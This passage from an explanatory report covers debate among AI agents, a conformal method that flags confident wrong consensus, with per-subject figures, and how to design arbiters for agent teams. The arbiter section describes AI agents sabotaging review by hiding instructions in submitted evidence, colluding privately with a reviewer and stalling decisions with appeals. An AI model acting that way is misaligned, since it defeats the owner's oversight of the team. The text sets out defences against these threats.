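The guarantee also requires choosing the round of debate in advance, so it doesn't apply if the system acts as soon as any round leaves one answer. The old questions must be a fair sample of the new ones, too. If the shop starts selling abroad, a threshold based on domestic orders may be wrong. Wang and colleagues split each set of questions at random, so their main experiments don't test such a change. Even so, with a different team of agents, the right answer was on the list for 90.5% to 92.6% of physics questions, depending on the round, below the 95% target.

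### What the method caught and what it withheld

The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on difficult exam questions with up to ten options. Debate made the majority answer more accurate in all eight subjects. But of the 1,963 test questions on which the agents disagreed at first, there were 469 (23.9%) on which all the agents had agreed on a wrong answer by the third and final round. On another 117 questions, the agents had agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

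The method caught 480 of these 586 cases (81.9%), meaning that it left more than one answer on the list. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate count for the 469 questions that began with a disagreement, but the method must have caught at least 363 of them (77%), because there were only 117 other cases.

It also withheld 31.9% of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers, or about 1,095, so a person would have had to review roughly two correct answers for every wrong one. But the error rate among the unanimous answers that the system acted on would have fallen from about 15% to 4%.

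| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers caught | Correct unanimous answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The overall figures average over large differences between subjects. In law, the system kept on its list any answer with a probability of at least 0.3%, so it withheld nearly everything, right or wrong. The average list had almost seven of the ten options, which is little help to the person who has to choose. Even when the system could act in any round that left one answer, it acted on only 6.2% of law questions. In mathematics, an answer needed a probability of at least 26% to stay on the list, so a confident mistake was usually the only answer left, and the system acted on it.

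Demanding more certainty doesn't solve this. With α at 1%, the lists in most subjects grew as the debate went on. Debate made the agents more confident in their remaining mistakes and left the right answers to those questions with almost no probability, so the system had to keep nearly every option to include them.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the top answer's probability reached 95%, worked about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and withheld 26.8% of the correct ones. The conformal method's advantages are the guarantee and the shortlist. A team that needs neither can use the simple rule, provided it checks the rule against old questions.

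### Captured and overloaded arbiters

A saboteur can manipulate an arbiter by hiding instructions in the evidence it submits, or a worker can agree privately with the reviewer to get its changes through. Whoever picks the arbiter can also influence the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that represented all four families equally with other panels, which reached a different result in 18.5% of comparisons. The planner should therefore choose the arbiter before a dispute arises, and the workers should have no say in the choice.

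Separating the arbiter from the workers removes some of its motives to favour one side. The arbiter should not write any of the disputed code, earn credit for merged changes or have a private channel to any worker. It should also check submitted evidence and never treat it as instructions. Separation does little to prevent shared mistakes if the arbiter runs on the same model as the workers, so it is better to use a different model or a test.

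Rotating arbiters limits how long a captured one can do damage, and makes private deals harder because workers don't know who will judge the next dispute. If the arbiters are all copies of one model, however, they share its biases. Using different models keeps one model's biases from affecting every dispute, but the outcome of a single dispute may then depend on whose turn it is. For an important decision, it is better to ask two different models and treat a disagreement as no verdict.

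An appeal is most useful when it goes to a different kind of arbiter, for example from a judge to a test or from the planner to the owner, because another copy of the same judge would often repeat the mistake. The team also needs to limit appeals, or a saboteur could use them to delay every decision. A sensible rule would allow one appeal per dispute, and only on the basis of new evidence or a specific error in the recorded reason.

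A careful arbiter can still hold up the whole team, as Cursor found when hundreds of workers queued for its integrator. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the method sent about 39% of unanimous answers to a person. At that rate, a team that produced 200 unanimous answers a day would send its owner about 78, which would take 13 hours to review at ten minutes each. The owner would probably start approving the first answer on each list without opening the evidence.

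The planner can shorten the queue by running tests first and grouping similar cases, since one ruling on whole-order discounts may settle twenty questions about refunds. It can also make provisional choices where mistakes are easy to reverse, and leave the owner decisions that are expensive or hard to undo. It can occasionally include an old dispute with a known answer to check whether the owner or any other arbiter is still reading the cases.
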